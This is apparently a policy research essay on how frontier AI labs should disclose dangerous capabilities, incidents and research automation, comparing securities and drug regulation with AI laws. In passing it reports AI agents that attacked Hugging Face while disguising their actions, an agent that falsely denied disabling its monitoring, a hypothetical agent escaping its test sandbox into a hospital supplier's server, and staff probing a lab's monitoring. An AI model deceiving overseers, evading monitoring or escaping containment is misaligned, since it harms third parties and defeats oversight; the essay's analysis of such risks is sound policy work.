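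On safety, Charnock and colleagues separate training that shapes how a model behaves from safeguards that catch it misbehaving. Labs can usually describe the training without revealing a particular weakness. Details of the safeguards could help hackers. They could also help a misaligned model, since future models may learn from what labs publish online. Labs can still disclose a fair amount about their safeguards. Anthropic's August report has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use, which covers code review, the isolated environments in which models run, and the limitations of these measures.

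Charnock and colleagues worry that when labs disclose their rules on prohibited uses, a company could point to a competitor's weaker rules to justify not improving its own. Anthropic already makes a related argument in its policy. Since February, it has no longer promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals do, because pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace. That may be true, but this argument makes it more important for a lab to publish both the total risk from its models and how much they add to the risk from everyone else's. According to Mowshowitz, the August report gives both.

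Disclosure may also speed up the race between labs, as Charnock and colleagues fear. After the August report, one AI analyst told Axios that if rivals slowed down and Anthropic did not pause internally, Anthropic would most likely be first to reach AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. A rival that believes this has a reason to hurry. But one analyst's opinion is weak evidence, and competitors could probably guess anyway that Anthropic had stronger models in-house.

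Charnock and colleagues would apply their 90-day limit to the whole report, and would also require a new report whenever a lab's use of internal models changes significantly. They discuss a proposal by Delaney and others to define a significant change as one that invalidates the lab's last published safety case. The length of the report would depend on how much had changed, so a quarter with little change would need only a brief confirmation. But the lab itself would judge whether its safety case still held, so a lab that wrongly believed it did would fail to report the change when required.

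### Measuring AI's part in research

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal version of this kind of reporting, which would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The framework would give the federal government a closer look at that work while Jay Clayton's task force shapes its relationship with the labs (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A federal duty would be useful because officials can learn little from incidents and launches about how far AI has taken over research. To compare labs, though, they would need figures as well as descriptions.

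OpenAI has published a figure of the kind they might ask for. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 25% for writing code that serves models to customers to 79% for monitoring training runs.

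This is a good start for a reportable measure, because it concerns real work, fixes the length of the task and can be repeated every month. But it counts only the tasks that staff chose to hand over, so it can change when the agents do not. Suppose, for simplicity, that staff gave the agents only the two kinds of work above, and that 39% of the tasks were monitoring:

(0.39 × 79%) + (0.61 × 25%) ≈ 46%

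If staff noticed how good the agents were at monitoring and raised its share to 60%, the result would be:

(0.60 × 79%) + (0.40 × 25%) ≈ 57%

The score would rise by 11 points with no improvement in the agents. It could also stay flat while the agents improve quickly, if better agents lead staff to give them harder problems.

People could also mistake 46% for the share of research that AI does. If tasks of this length took up a third of researchers' time and staff handed them all to agents, agents that completed 46% of them would free about 15% of researchers' time. Researchers would then work about 1.18 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.85), or less than that if they had to check the agents' work. This estimate leaves out any experiments the agents might run that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

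CoBench has the opposite weakness. Its 449 problems stay the same, so a higher score means a better model, but the problems may become out of date as the lab's work changes. A regulator could ask for both kinds of figure, broken down by type of work and length of task. OpenAI's spending figure, a median of $2,400 of AI per researcher per day at list prices, would be a useful cross-check. If a lab's spending rose sharply while its reported success rate stayed flat, the lab would need to explain why.

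### Evaluators inside the labs

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can't easily check what a lab reports about its internal models. They think labs have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement stays on the record. This argument is less reassuring for an internal model like Model 2 than for a public one, because customers can't try the model and find that the lab was wrong.

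Outside evaluators can assess a lab's internal models if the lab gives them access. In May 2026 METR published the first cross-company assessment of internal models, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable ones. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report was much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes itself as "relatively lightweight". It came out on October 20, more than two months after the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

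Both labs have since agreed to closer scrutiny. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Access | What the company can do to a report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto it or redact any part |
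| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Employee-like access for six staff | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, announced in November | Whatever each one's agreed scope covers | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

Evaluators with this kind of access could learn of the next model like Model 2 as staff start using it, and watch how they use it. They could also check whether a figure like OpenAI's 46% was counted sensibly. Anthropic compared METR's six staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. But bank examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to make changes, and they usually keep their findings confidential. METR's staff can publish their findings but can't order changes, and they are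 there because Anthropic agreed to have them.

The right to redact matters most for unreleased models, because a lab could treat nearly everything about them as confidential, including their existence. Anthropic's promise to keep redactions narrow is therefore more useful than OpenAI's broader wording. The evaluator can also tell readers whether redactions they can't see affected the conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues did something like this by stating that they had not changed any conclusion during Anthropic's review.

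If an evaluator found that an internal model could carry out a major cyberattack by itself, publishing the details immediately would be unsafe, but waiting for redactions would leave officials uninformed. The evaluator would need permission, agreed in advance, to report the finding to a government agency without asking the lab first.

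## How the cases compare

A drug company that does not disclose a patient's death can lose the right to sell the drug, but Anthropic would have faced no obvious penalty for never telling the public about Model 2. The table compares all nine cases. For the three 2026 episodes, it shows what the labs did, because few rules applied.

| Case | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public | Who verifies | If the company breaks the rule |
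|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities materiality | A fact that matters to a reasonable investor, when a rule requires the company to speak | Quarterly and annual reports; four business days for a material cyber incident | SEC and investors | Everything the company files | SEC staff and shareholders' lawyers, mostly afterwards | Lawsuits by shareholders or the SEC |
| Anthropic's prospectus | Selling shares to the public | Before the sale | SEC in confidence, then everyone | The whole prospectus | Banks and directors, who can be liable; the SEC comments but does not vouch | Investors can recover up to the offer price |
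| Adverse drug events | Serious, unexpected harm (in trials, only if the drug is a suspected cause) | 15 days, or 7 for deaths and life-threatening events in trials | FDA, and doctors running trials | Reports on approved drugs | FDA staff, who also hear from doctors and patients | Loss of approval |
| Trial registration | First patient enrols; last main measurement | 21 days; one year for results, with extensions | Public registry | Plan and results | Anyone who counts the missing results | Fines above $12,000 a day, none on record |
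| State AI laws | Release; critical safety incident; scheduled summary of internal use | At release; 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois; usually every three months | State agencies, and the public for release reports | Safety frameworks, release reports, yearly incident totals | Nobody routinely; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
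| EU AI Act and code | 10²⁵ operations; sale; serious incident | Two weeks; by release or 15 business days later; 2 to 15 days | AI Office | List of models, some summaries | AI Office, which can test models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; limits on sale |
| OpenAI's incidents | OpenAI's own discovery | None; OpenAI told one victim a week after the attack and another after 84 days | Victims, then the public | Statements, a technical report, 19 cases by mid-October | Three invited researchers; later, California's subpoena | No reporting penalty; California sued under other laws |
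| Mythos Preview | Anthropic's view of the model's hacking ability | None | About 50 organisations, US and UK officials, then the public | Test scores and a system card | UK testers; contractors for a sample of flaws | No penalty for choosing other recipients |
| Model 2 | A date in Anthropic's own policy | Every three to six months | The public | A redacted risk report | METR, from Anthropic's internal version | No clear penalty |

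Under the newest AI rules, New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. That is shorter than the FDA's deadline, which is a week even for a death in a drug trial. But New York's deadline covers only a handful of extreme events, while the FDA's covers every unexpected death that doctors have reason to think the drug caused.

The cases differ more in the verification column. In the drug and securities cases, outsiders have some way to catch a company that fails to disclose. Doctors can report a drug reaction themselves, anyone can count the trials with no reported results, and shareholders' lawyers go through old filings after a share price falls. AI labs mostly choose who checks them. The main exceptions are the EU's AI Office and prosecutors with a subpoena. A regulator's involvement can also provide less assurance than it seems to. For example, it is a crime to claim that the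 SEC approved Anthropic's prospectus.

### The interest each older regime protects

Securities law protects investors, so applying it to AI would leave out people a model might hurt who own no shares in the lab. It would also do little to limit proliferation, because company filings are public. A lab could not warn its investors about a new attack method without also telling hackers.

Adverse event reporting protects patients, and it works when many people take the same product and each injury is a small part of the total. It does not protect bystanders, such as the owner of a server that an AI agent enters, and it does little about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

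Trial registration protects the integrity of evidence. A sponsor that registers on time and posts its results within a year has done everything the registry requires, however alarming the results are. That is safe enough for drugs, because a separate rule requires the sponsor to send urgent warnings to the FDA. If lawmakers copied only the registry, a lab could find in a registered test that its model gives someone real help making a pathogen, keep using the model for months, and still meet the deadline for posting results.

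The new AI laws aim to protect public safety, but they work mainly through officials and keep incident reports confidential, which leaves voters and investors uninformed.

### Three ways of drawing a line

When California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires it to consider whether a company can know in advance if the law covers it, how complicated that question is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. These are good tests for any disclosure trigger, along with whether it catches the dangerous cases.

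A rule that relies on the company's judgement, such as materiality, can catch dangers that no lawmaker thought of. It does badly on the other tests because outsiders can't see whether the company judged honestly. It typically fails when a company with bad news decides the news isn't important yet, as Matrixx did with the early warnings about Zicam.

The capability thresholds in labs' safety policies often depend on the same kind of judgement, though they look firmer. Google DeepMind's conditional pledge, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, applies only if the company also decides that telling the authorities "will facilitate safety of frontier AI". Barnett explains that firmer thresholds are hard to write because it is hard to translate a benchmark score into a level of risk. Researchers have only begun to work out how AI could cause a catastrophe, and benchmarks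 often miss important abilities.

Defined categories, like the FDA's "serious" and "unexpected", are easier to apply because a company and a regulator can argue about the facts of a case instead of its importance. They typically fail by leaving out an alarming event. The clearest example is the attack on Hugging Face, which California's law didn't cover.

Small differences in wording can greatly change which incidents a company must report. SB 53, for example, has two definitions of a critical safety incident. Under its whistleblower protections, the theft of a model's weights counts if it leads to death, injury or loss of property. The definition used for company reporting leaves out loss of property. If thieves used stolen weights to take $10 million from bank accounts, the theft would meet the first definition, but the company would not have to report it.

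Vague wording can also make a rule depend on judgement again. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades control, but only "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This is circular, and a lab's lawyers could still be arguing over whether it applies when the 72 hours allowed run out.

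A fixed input or date, such as an amount of training computation or the enrolment of a first patient, does best on California's tests because both sides know in advance when the duty starts. The typical failure is that the number stops tracking the danger it stands for. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that a training run at the threshold of 10²⁵ operations cost tens of millions of euros and that a handful of companies built such models. The code's drafters later cited estimates in the hundreds.

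Moving the number doesn't solve this. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient each year, the low end of Barnett's range. To keep catching models as able as those that 10²⁵ operations produced at the start, the Commission would have to lower the threshold after three years to:

10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³

But it would have to raise the threshold to keep ordinary models out and cover only the leading labs, so a single number can't meet both this goal and the previous one.

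Dates fail in a different way, because dangerous things can happen between them, as they could in the gaps between Anthropic's risk reports.

Most real rules mix these methods, and the order matters. The SEC's cybersecurity rule puts the company's judgement first, so a company can delay disclosure by being slow to judge. The EU puts the fixed test first, so a company whose model meets the test breaks the law if it does nothing. Under the article on notification published by the European Commission, the company can still argue that its model isn't dangerous, but only in a notice that it already has to send.

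### Before harm and after it

Disclosure after harm is more certain, because someone has already lost a file, money or their life, and investigators can establish when. Disclosure before harm is a forecast, which may be wrong, and publishing it may frighten people for nothing. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may lock in bad rules and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

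Most reporting so far has come after harm. Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but only of tangible harms from AI systems already in use. Neither Mythos Preview in April 2026 nor Model 2 in August would have qualified for inclusion.

The California legislature hoped that incident reports would give earlier warning. It wrote in SB 53 that they would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". But three of the law's four kinds of incident count only if someone has already been harmed.

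Reporting after harm also works only if somebody notices the harm. Companies that signed the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases. California only requires large labs to describe how they identify incidents. Even the EU's searches would have missed the Medicare break-in, because nobody in Australia had noticed it.

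The older regimes require some disclosure before harm occurs, but mostly from companies seeking something, such as permission to give a drug to people or money from the public. Model 2 has no counterpart under those regimes, because Anthropic needed no permission to use it.

Three other features of the AI cases are also new:

- **Telling people can spread the danger.** A lab's report on a dangerous model can contain a recipe. The EU code's examples of what to tell the AI Office include new architectures that make much better use of computing power, and discoveries that suggest new ways to make models more capable.
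- **The product can hide what it did.** Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face disguised their actions, and a later OpenAI agent falsely denied disabling its monitoring. A drug doesn't alter its own trial records.
- **The victims may have no connection to the company.** Patients and shareholders know whose product they bought. Hugging Face did not know whose agent was attacking it.

The software industry's process for reporting flaws comes closest to a precedent for handling dangerous information, but it was designed for individual flaws, not for a general ability to find them.

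### Four positions

Most people who argue about disclosure lean towards one of four positions, though many combine them.

The narrowest rule would make labs **report incidents only**. The Frontier Model Forum comes close to this. Supporters would say that an incident is a fact, while calling a capability dangerous is an opinion about what might happen. A careful lab would have little paperwork, officials would have time to read each report, and hackers would learn mainly about past attacks. OpenAI's experience over the summer supports this view, since the Hugging Face attack revealed abilities that had not shown up in the agents' test scores. So do the liver injuries from Hydroxycut, which were unusual enough for doctors to report. Vioxx is harder for supporters to explain, because its victims had ordinary heart attacks. Mythos Preview is harder still, because it had caused no publicly known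 incident when Anthropic announced it. A lab required to report only incidents could have sold it that week and left software companies to learn of its abilities from attacks.

Others want labs to **publish by default** and justify anything they keep secret. They can cite Paxil, where the FDA had all the paediatric trials but most doctors who prescribed the drug to children did not. Charnock and colleagues favour public summaries with the details kept private, but they also say that labs like to look "best in class" and may adopt better practices when a competitor shows them in public. Another point in favour of publishing by default is that OpenAI added details to its account after outsiders asked for them and Hugging Face published its own report.

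The unfixed software flaws are the main problem for a rule of publishing by default, because publishing their details would have helped attackers. Supporters can reply that a default allows exceptions, but somebody has to approve those exceptions, and if the lab does it alone, the rule again depends on the company's judgement. Trial registration is also a problem for them, because more than a fifth of the trials that should have results in the registry still don't.

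Kolt and colleagues and Barnett would rather have labs **tell governments in confidence**, because they think officials can act on a warning without passing it to hackers. Barnett warns that without a duty to report, a lab could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where regulators can inspect new aircraft technology, and with finance, where regulators see new products early. To address labs' fear of reporting while rivals stay silent, they propose that each lab pay a sum in advance and get it back in stages as long as it reports in good faith.

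Anthropic's share sale shows that confidential disclosure can work before public disclosure. The company gave the SEC a draft of its registration statement on June 1, 147 days before the public saw one. But the Paxil case counts against confidential disclosure as much as it supports publication, since confidential files did not help the doctors. The Australian government took two weeks to tell the public about the Medicare breach. The export controls on Anthropic's models may also lead labs to keep quiet. When a lab does report in confidence, the public can't tell whether officials did anything.

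The last position is to **rely on investors and liability**. Its supporters would say that investors have money at stake, pay lawyers to look for omissions, and don't need Congress to predict the next danger. The penalties can also be large. Alphabet's $350 million settlement over the Google+ bug was 350 times California's maximum fine for a lab that hides one incident. Anthropic's prospectus also supports their view, because in it the company admitted, at some legal risk, that its models could meaningfully help people trying to make weapons.

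OpenAI is private, so it had no duty to tell the stock market about its agents. The legal test of materiality measures what matters to investors, which leaves out most of the damage to strangers. Investors may also push a lab to play down risks. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted its filing to sound as much like a normal company's as possible. Mills reports that Anthropic has about $750 billion in computing commitments. Some of its contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while its customers can cut their spending quickly. A warning that scared customers away could therefore leave Anthropic paying for computing power it didn't need.

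Dario Amodei was blunter in public a month before the filing. Ortutay reports that he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Securities law gives investors a remedy if a company misleads them about such a risk, but it does much less to make the company disclose the risk.

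## Which developments to report, to whom and how fast

Each of these positions fails on at least one of the nine cases. A better rule would combine triggers from several regimes and set a separate deadline and level of detail for reports to each recipient. It would apply to the few companies that train frontier models, and would cover their internal models as well as released ones.

### Five triggers

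| Trigger | What starts the clock | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A test result over the line, or a lab's conclusion that it can no longer rule one out | Drug companies' duty to report alarming laboratory findings; OpenAI's August warning about Astra |
| Unexpected jump | A score more than three months ahead of trend | The drug-trial rule on known reactions that become markedly more frequent |
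| Registered evaluation | The planned end of a test the lab filed in advance | Clinical trial registries |
| Incident or near miss | Facts that support a reasonable belief that it happened | New York and Illinois for the clock, the EU code for stolen weights, GovAI for near misses |
| AI's share of the lab's research | A rise of ten percentage points, or 90 days since the last report | Quarterly company filings; Charnock and colleagues' 90-day limit |

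The jump trigger needs a definition of "unexpected", and Mythos Preview provides a test case. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses an index that combines many AI tests and had been rising by about 15.7 points a year. Mythos Preview came out two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and, by the blogger's reading of a chart, scored about 8 points more. The trend would have predicted:

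15.7 × 2/12 ≈ 2.6 points

The other 5.4 points equal about four months of progress, so a reporting threshold of three months would have covered Mythos Preview. It would not have covered Model 2, which staff used heavily but had only a small lead on general tests.

A jump also can't show up on a test that models have already mastered. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20% on a test of reproducing research results in 2024 to the ceiling fifteen months later. Labs would have to replace a test before models master it, perhaps when one first scores 80%.

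The research trigger is the hardest to define. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) found in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI's work on AI research or don't specify which figures to report. They suggest that governments consider requiring standard figures. The paper's contributors include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the idea has some support inside the labs.

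One measure that could trigger a report is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose at Anthropic from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If every doubling triggered a report, Anthropic would have filed four in those five months, the first at a trivial 2%. If every ten-point rise triggered one, it would have filed two, at 11% and 21%.

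Anthropic's threshold depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, which would make a poor trigger for reporting because estimates of what doubling takes differ widely. Anthropic estimated that it would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up researchers' work about five times would be enough, and reads another group's forecasting model as implying eight. A lab whose staff worked eight times as fast could therefore be past the threshold by one estimate and far short of it by another. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI had fully automated it.

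A report on research automation should start a conversation with officials, not automatically stop the research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its published figures would trigger limits, and that none of the figures measures how well staff still understand the work. Officials could ask about that understanding.

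### Where to draw the line

Google DeepMind's pledge to inform governments applies only once a model poses a material risk, which is too late for officials to prepare. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends requiring staff to report capabilities well below the level that would pause development. That proposal is for a project run by the US government, where the people in charge would already be close to the work. Officials who regulate a private lab know less, so they need at least as much warning.

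The buffer should cover the progress a lab will make while officials get ready, plus the error in the test:

reporting line = pause line − (monthly gain × months officials need) − margin of error

With invented numbers, suppose a lab tests whether its models can break into 50 programs and will pause if one succeeds on 30. Its models gain 2 programs a month, officials need four months to get software makers ready, and scores vary by about 3. The reporting line is then:

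30 − (2 × 4) − 3 = 19

Mythos Preview improved about three times as fast as the trend. A buffer wide enough for that pace would put the line at 30 − 24 − 3 = 3 programs, and nearly every model would cross it. A separate jump trigger handles sudden progress better than a very low line.

For dangerous abilities that have no score, a lab could report the steps that lead up to them. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* compares these steps to a burglar's skills. Opening a vault takes locksmithing, which takes good hand-eye coordination. Hand-eye coordination is useful for almost everything, so reporting it would be pointless, and reporting should start at locksmithing. For an AI that deceives its developer, the paper's sequence begins with reasoning about itself and ends with gaming safety tests unnoticed. Reasoning about the need to undermine oversight comes in between, and would be a sensible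 place to start reporting.

### False alarms

Lower reporting thresholds bring in more reports, most of them about models that will turn out to be harmless. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, warns that vague definitions can cause both too many reports and too few. Some companies report everything to avoid liability, while others stay quiet because they fear that the legal protections won't cover a report. The paper cites the US hotline for child sexual abuse material as a system with this kind of problem.

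Suppose an agency can investigate 40 reports a year. The numbers are invented.

| | Reports | Real dangers among them | Real dangers investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| High line | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Low line, investigated at random | 200 | 10 | 2 |
| Low line, with a screen that catches 80% of real dangers | 200 | 10 | 8 |

Lowering the reporting threshold without a way to sort the reports would halve the number of dangers officials investigate. A short standard form would make sorting easier. It could ask for the type of capability, how far it is from the threshold, who can use the model, and whether anyone is in immediate danger.

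False alarms also hurt the labs, which have had reason to fear sales restrictions since the export controls of June 2026. Officials should therefore not restrict a model based on a first report alone, and a lab should be able to withdraw its report if further tests show it was a false alarm.

### A test for each recipient

Whether to tell somebody depends on what they could do with the information and on how likely it is to escape. A lab should disclose when:

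harm the recipient's action would avert × chance it acts > harm from a leak × chance of a leak

Suppose a lab finds a new way for its model to break into a common type of server. The full report contains the method, and attackers who obtained it would do $2 billion of damage. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Recipient | Harm averted × chance it acts | Leak harm × chance of a leak | Send the full report? |
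|---|---|---|---|
| Security agency | 1,000 × 50% = 500 | 2,000 × 2% = 40 | Yes |
| Regulator | 300 × 40% = 120 | 2,000 × 5% = 100 | Barely |
| Other developers | 400 × 50% = 200 | 2,000 × 20% = 400 | No |
| Public | 500 × 30% = 150 | 2,000 × 100% = 2,000 | No |

Publishing a method is the same as leaking it, so the chance of a leak to the public is 100%. A summary without the method would do less damage in the wrong hands, say $100 million. If other developers had a 50% chance of using the summary to avert $300 million of harm, the expected benefit of sharing it with them would be $150 million, well above the $20 million of expected harm from a leak. If the public's benefit from the summary were $120 million, it would only slightly exceed the $100 million of harm from publishing it. Once software makers have fixed their servers, that harm might fall to $20 million, making the case for publication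 much stronger. The main reason to delay publication is to allow time for those fixes, so the delay should end once they are made.

The estimates can be rough. In this example, the security agency should get the report unless its chance of a leak is above 25%. The case for reporting to the regulator is more sensitive to the estimates, because it should count only the harm that the security agency would not have prevented anyway. If that harm were $100 million, the benefit would drop to $40 million, well below the cost of $100 million. The regulator's staff could instead read the method at the lab without taking a copy.

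Information could leak from any recipient. METR, which holds confidential material from several labs, reported two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

A lab shouldn't apply the test by itself, since it would bear only a small part of either harm. Lawmakers could apply the test once to each type of disclosure and write the results into the rule, leaving officials to approve exceptions. The test also doesn't count how much voters benefit from knowing what companies are doing, so labs should eventually tell the public something even when the comparison is close.

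### Deadlines and detail

| Recipient | First notice | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a system that an agent entered | 24 hours after the lab identifies the owner | Everything needed to close the hole |
| Government coordinator and security agencies | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | Full, including the method |
| Regulator | Short form in 72 hours, written report in 15 days | Scores, safeguards and decisions; the method at the lab only |
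| Other developers | 14 days | Type of ability, how to test for it, which safeguards worked |
| Public and investors | 30 days | Which trigger, what kind of ability, whether the model is in use |

The 72-hour deadline comes from New York and Illinois, and the 24-hour deadline for danger comes from California. A redacted version of the full report would follow after 90 days, the usual limit for disclosing software flaws. Near misses and research automation are less urgent, so a lab could have 15 days to report them to the regulator, a deadline taken from drug trials.

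The coordinator would be a single government desk that sorts reports and passes them to whichever agency can act, as *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes. Labs would then send their reports to one place, using one form. The desk would also accept reports from outside evaluators, independent researchers and victims, much as the FDA accepts them from doctors.

Emergency notices need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modeling one on CRITIC, a US system set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president. Any official could write a message, and the NSA sent it to every recipient at once, ahead of other traffic. In its first year, the system cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

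Officials could postpone the public notice, but only for limited periods, as under the SEC's rule on cyber incidents. Without that limit, uncertainty about whether publication is safe could keep a report secret indefinitely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts biology test results into material for the public, for trusted experts and for no one outside the lab. Information can be shared more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe. That standard is wise for a pathogen recipe, but it is too cautious for the fact that a test took place.

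A long delay would achieve little. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by four months. After that, attackers may have access to the capability whatever the first lab does, so 120 days is a reasonable limit.

### When the secret is also material

A listed lab that tells officials about a dangerous capability may be giving them information that would move its share price. In the US, Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") restricts sharing such information selectively. The SEC's adopting release explains that the rule applies when a company gives material non-public information to securities professionals, or to shareholders who may well trade on it. The company must then make the information public, at the same time if it shared it on purpose and promptly if by accident.

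Regulation FD mostly doesn't restrict what companies tell officials. Perkins Coie's *SEC Introduces New Fair Disclosure Rule* lists communications to government agencies among those the rule generally doesn't cover, while WilmerHale's *Practical Guidance for Living with Regulation FD* mentions "ordinary-course" communications with regulators. An emergency report that a model can attack power stations is not ordinary, so a disclosure law should state that reports under it are exempt from Regulation FD.

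Other developers are a harder case because some own shares in each other. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and belong to the Frontier Model Forum's information exchange. According to WilmerHale, Regulation FD doesn't apply to recipients who "expressly agree" to keep the information confidential. The Forum already limits how members may use what they learn, but a written confidentiality agreement would be safer.

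Insider trading law applies even where Regulation FD doesn't. Lab staff who know about the capability can't trade the lab's shares, and the STOCK Act of 2012 puts a similar duty on federal officials. But a rule that sends reports to several agencies and rival companies gives many more people information they could trade on. Every recipient should keep a list of who has read a report, and those people should not trade shares in any company it concerns until the public notice comes out. The lab should not sell or buy back its own shares during that time either, which would give it a reason to want the notice published quickly.

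The remaining conflict is with regular filings. Silence is usually lawful, but a lab that told the NSA about a dangerous capability on Monday could not safely describe the same danger as hypothetical in Friday's quarterly report. The simplest solution is to bring the public notice forward to the filing date. If officials object, the lab should tell the SEC in confidence and leave out of the filing any statement that the secret would make misleading. A lab about to sell new shares would have to delay the sale, because section 11 imposes stricter liability.

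### A new hacking ability in an unreleased model

In the earlier example, a lab finds on March 3 that its internal model can attack most common operating systems. Under California's law, the state might not hear about this for 90 days. If the model broke into 24 of the 50 test programs, it would be over the reporting line of 19 but under the pause line of 30.

The coordinator would receive the report by March 6 and pass it to CISA and the NSA. Other developers would learn by March 17 which test had revealed the ability, so that they could run it on their own models. The regulator would receive a written report by March 18. The public would get a short notice by April 2 and the redacted report by June 1. If the lab were publicly traded and filed its annual report on March 31, the public notice would come out two days early.

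*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* imagines a similar case in which CISA checks the result, agencies use the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure, and a hostile state that builds an equal model a year later achieves little with its attacks. Later events suggest this is optimistic. In November Anthropic still knew of no fix for most of the flaws it had reported, and OpenAI had quickly built a comparable model. Early notice would still help the agencies decide which systems to fix first.

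### A doubling of research automation

Suppose that AI completed 20% of a lab's research work with only high-level supervision on April 1, 30% on May 10 and 40% on June 20. The lab would report to the regulator by May 25 and again by July 5. It would break the figures down by type of work and length of task. As Chan and colleagues suggest, it would also report how it divides its spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and who oversees the AI when it works on high-stakes decisions.

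The regulator could then ask for an outside audit, better monitoring or more isolated systems. Rivals would not be told before the public, because they could do little to make the lab's research safer and the news might push them to automate faster. The public and investors would see the overall figure with the lab's next quarterly results. For a listed lab, that figure could well be material, and welcome to shareholders.

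If research sped up dramatically, 90 days would be too long to wait between reports. Chan and colleagues calculate from historical data that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of AI automating all of the work, assuming that returns to research held up and nothing else slowed progress. At that speed, 90 days would bring about two and a half years of progress at today's rate. The interval between reports should shorten as progress speeds up, so that each report covers about the same amount of change.

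### An agent that leaves its test environment

On a Friday night, an agent in a hacking test finds a way onto the internet and logs in to a hospital supplier's server. A monitoring tool raises an alert on Saturday. On Sunday morning an engineer reads the logs and sees the supplier's name, and on Tuesday the lab confirms what happened.

The deadlines run from Sunday, when the lab has facts that support a reasonable belief. It must tell the supplier by Monday morning and the coordinator by Wednesday. If the deadlines ran from confirmation, the supplier might not hear until Wednesday, and the vulnerability would still be open. If the supplier were abroad, the coordinator would also warn the supplier's government. Nobody warned Australia's government until 84 days after the Medicare breach.

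The lab would then have 30 days to search the logs of every test that used the same set-up, because there may have been other escapes. After 14 days, other developers would learn how the agent got out. That would probably have helped in 2026, when Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to.

If a firewall had stopped the agent, the event would be a near miss, and only the regulator would need a report. But some escapes will not set off an alert, so the coordinator needs to hear from victims as well as labs. In October METR described how one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses.

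### Labs that avoid testing

A lab can't report a result it doesn't have. If reporting a dangerous ability might delay a launch, the lab has a reason not to look for one. Suppose a test costs $1 million, there is a 30% chance that the model is over the line, and reporting would cost the lab $100 million in delays. These figures are invented too. Under a rule that applies only to test results, testing has an expected cost of:

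$1 million + (0.3 × $100 million) = $31 million

A lab can skip a test at no cost, so a missing test should count as a crossed line, as the phrase "no longer ruled out" in the first trigger implies. Skipping the test then costs the lab the full $100 million, and running it saves $69 million.

The rule also needs a timetable for testing. Hastings-Woodhouse found that in 2025 OpenAI had the strictest one, with tests at every doubling of effective computing power, a measure that adjusts for gains in training efficiency. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold. A model whose effective computing power had grown fivefold would have been tested twice at OpenAI, once at Anthropic and not at all at Google DeepMind. A reasonable minimum for all three would be a test at every doubling or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

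Labs could still avoid reporting by running weak tests. Registration makes weak tests easier to spot, and outside evaluators could rerun a sample, but a determined lab could probably get away with a poor test for a while.

### Officials who cannot act or keep secrets

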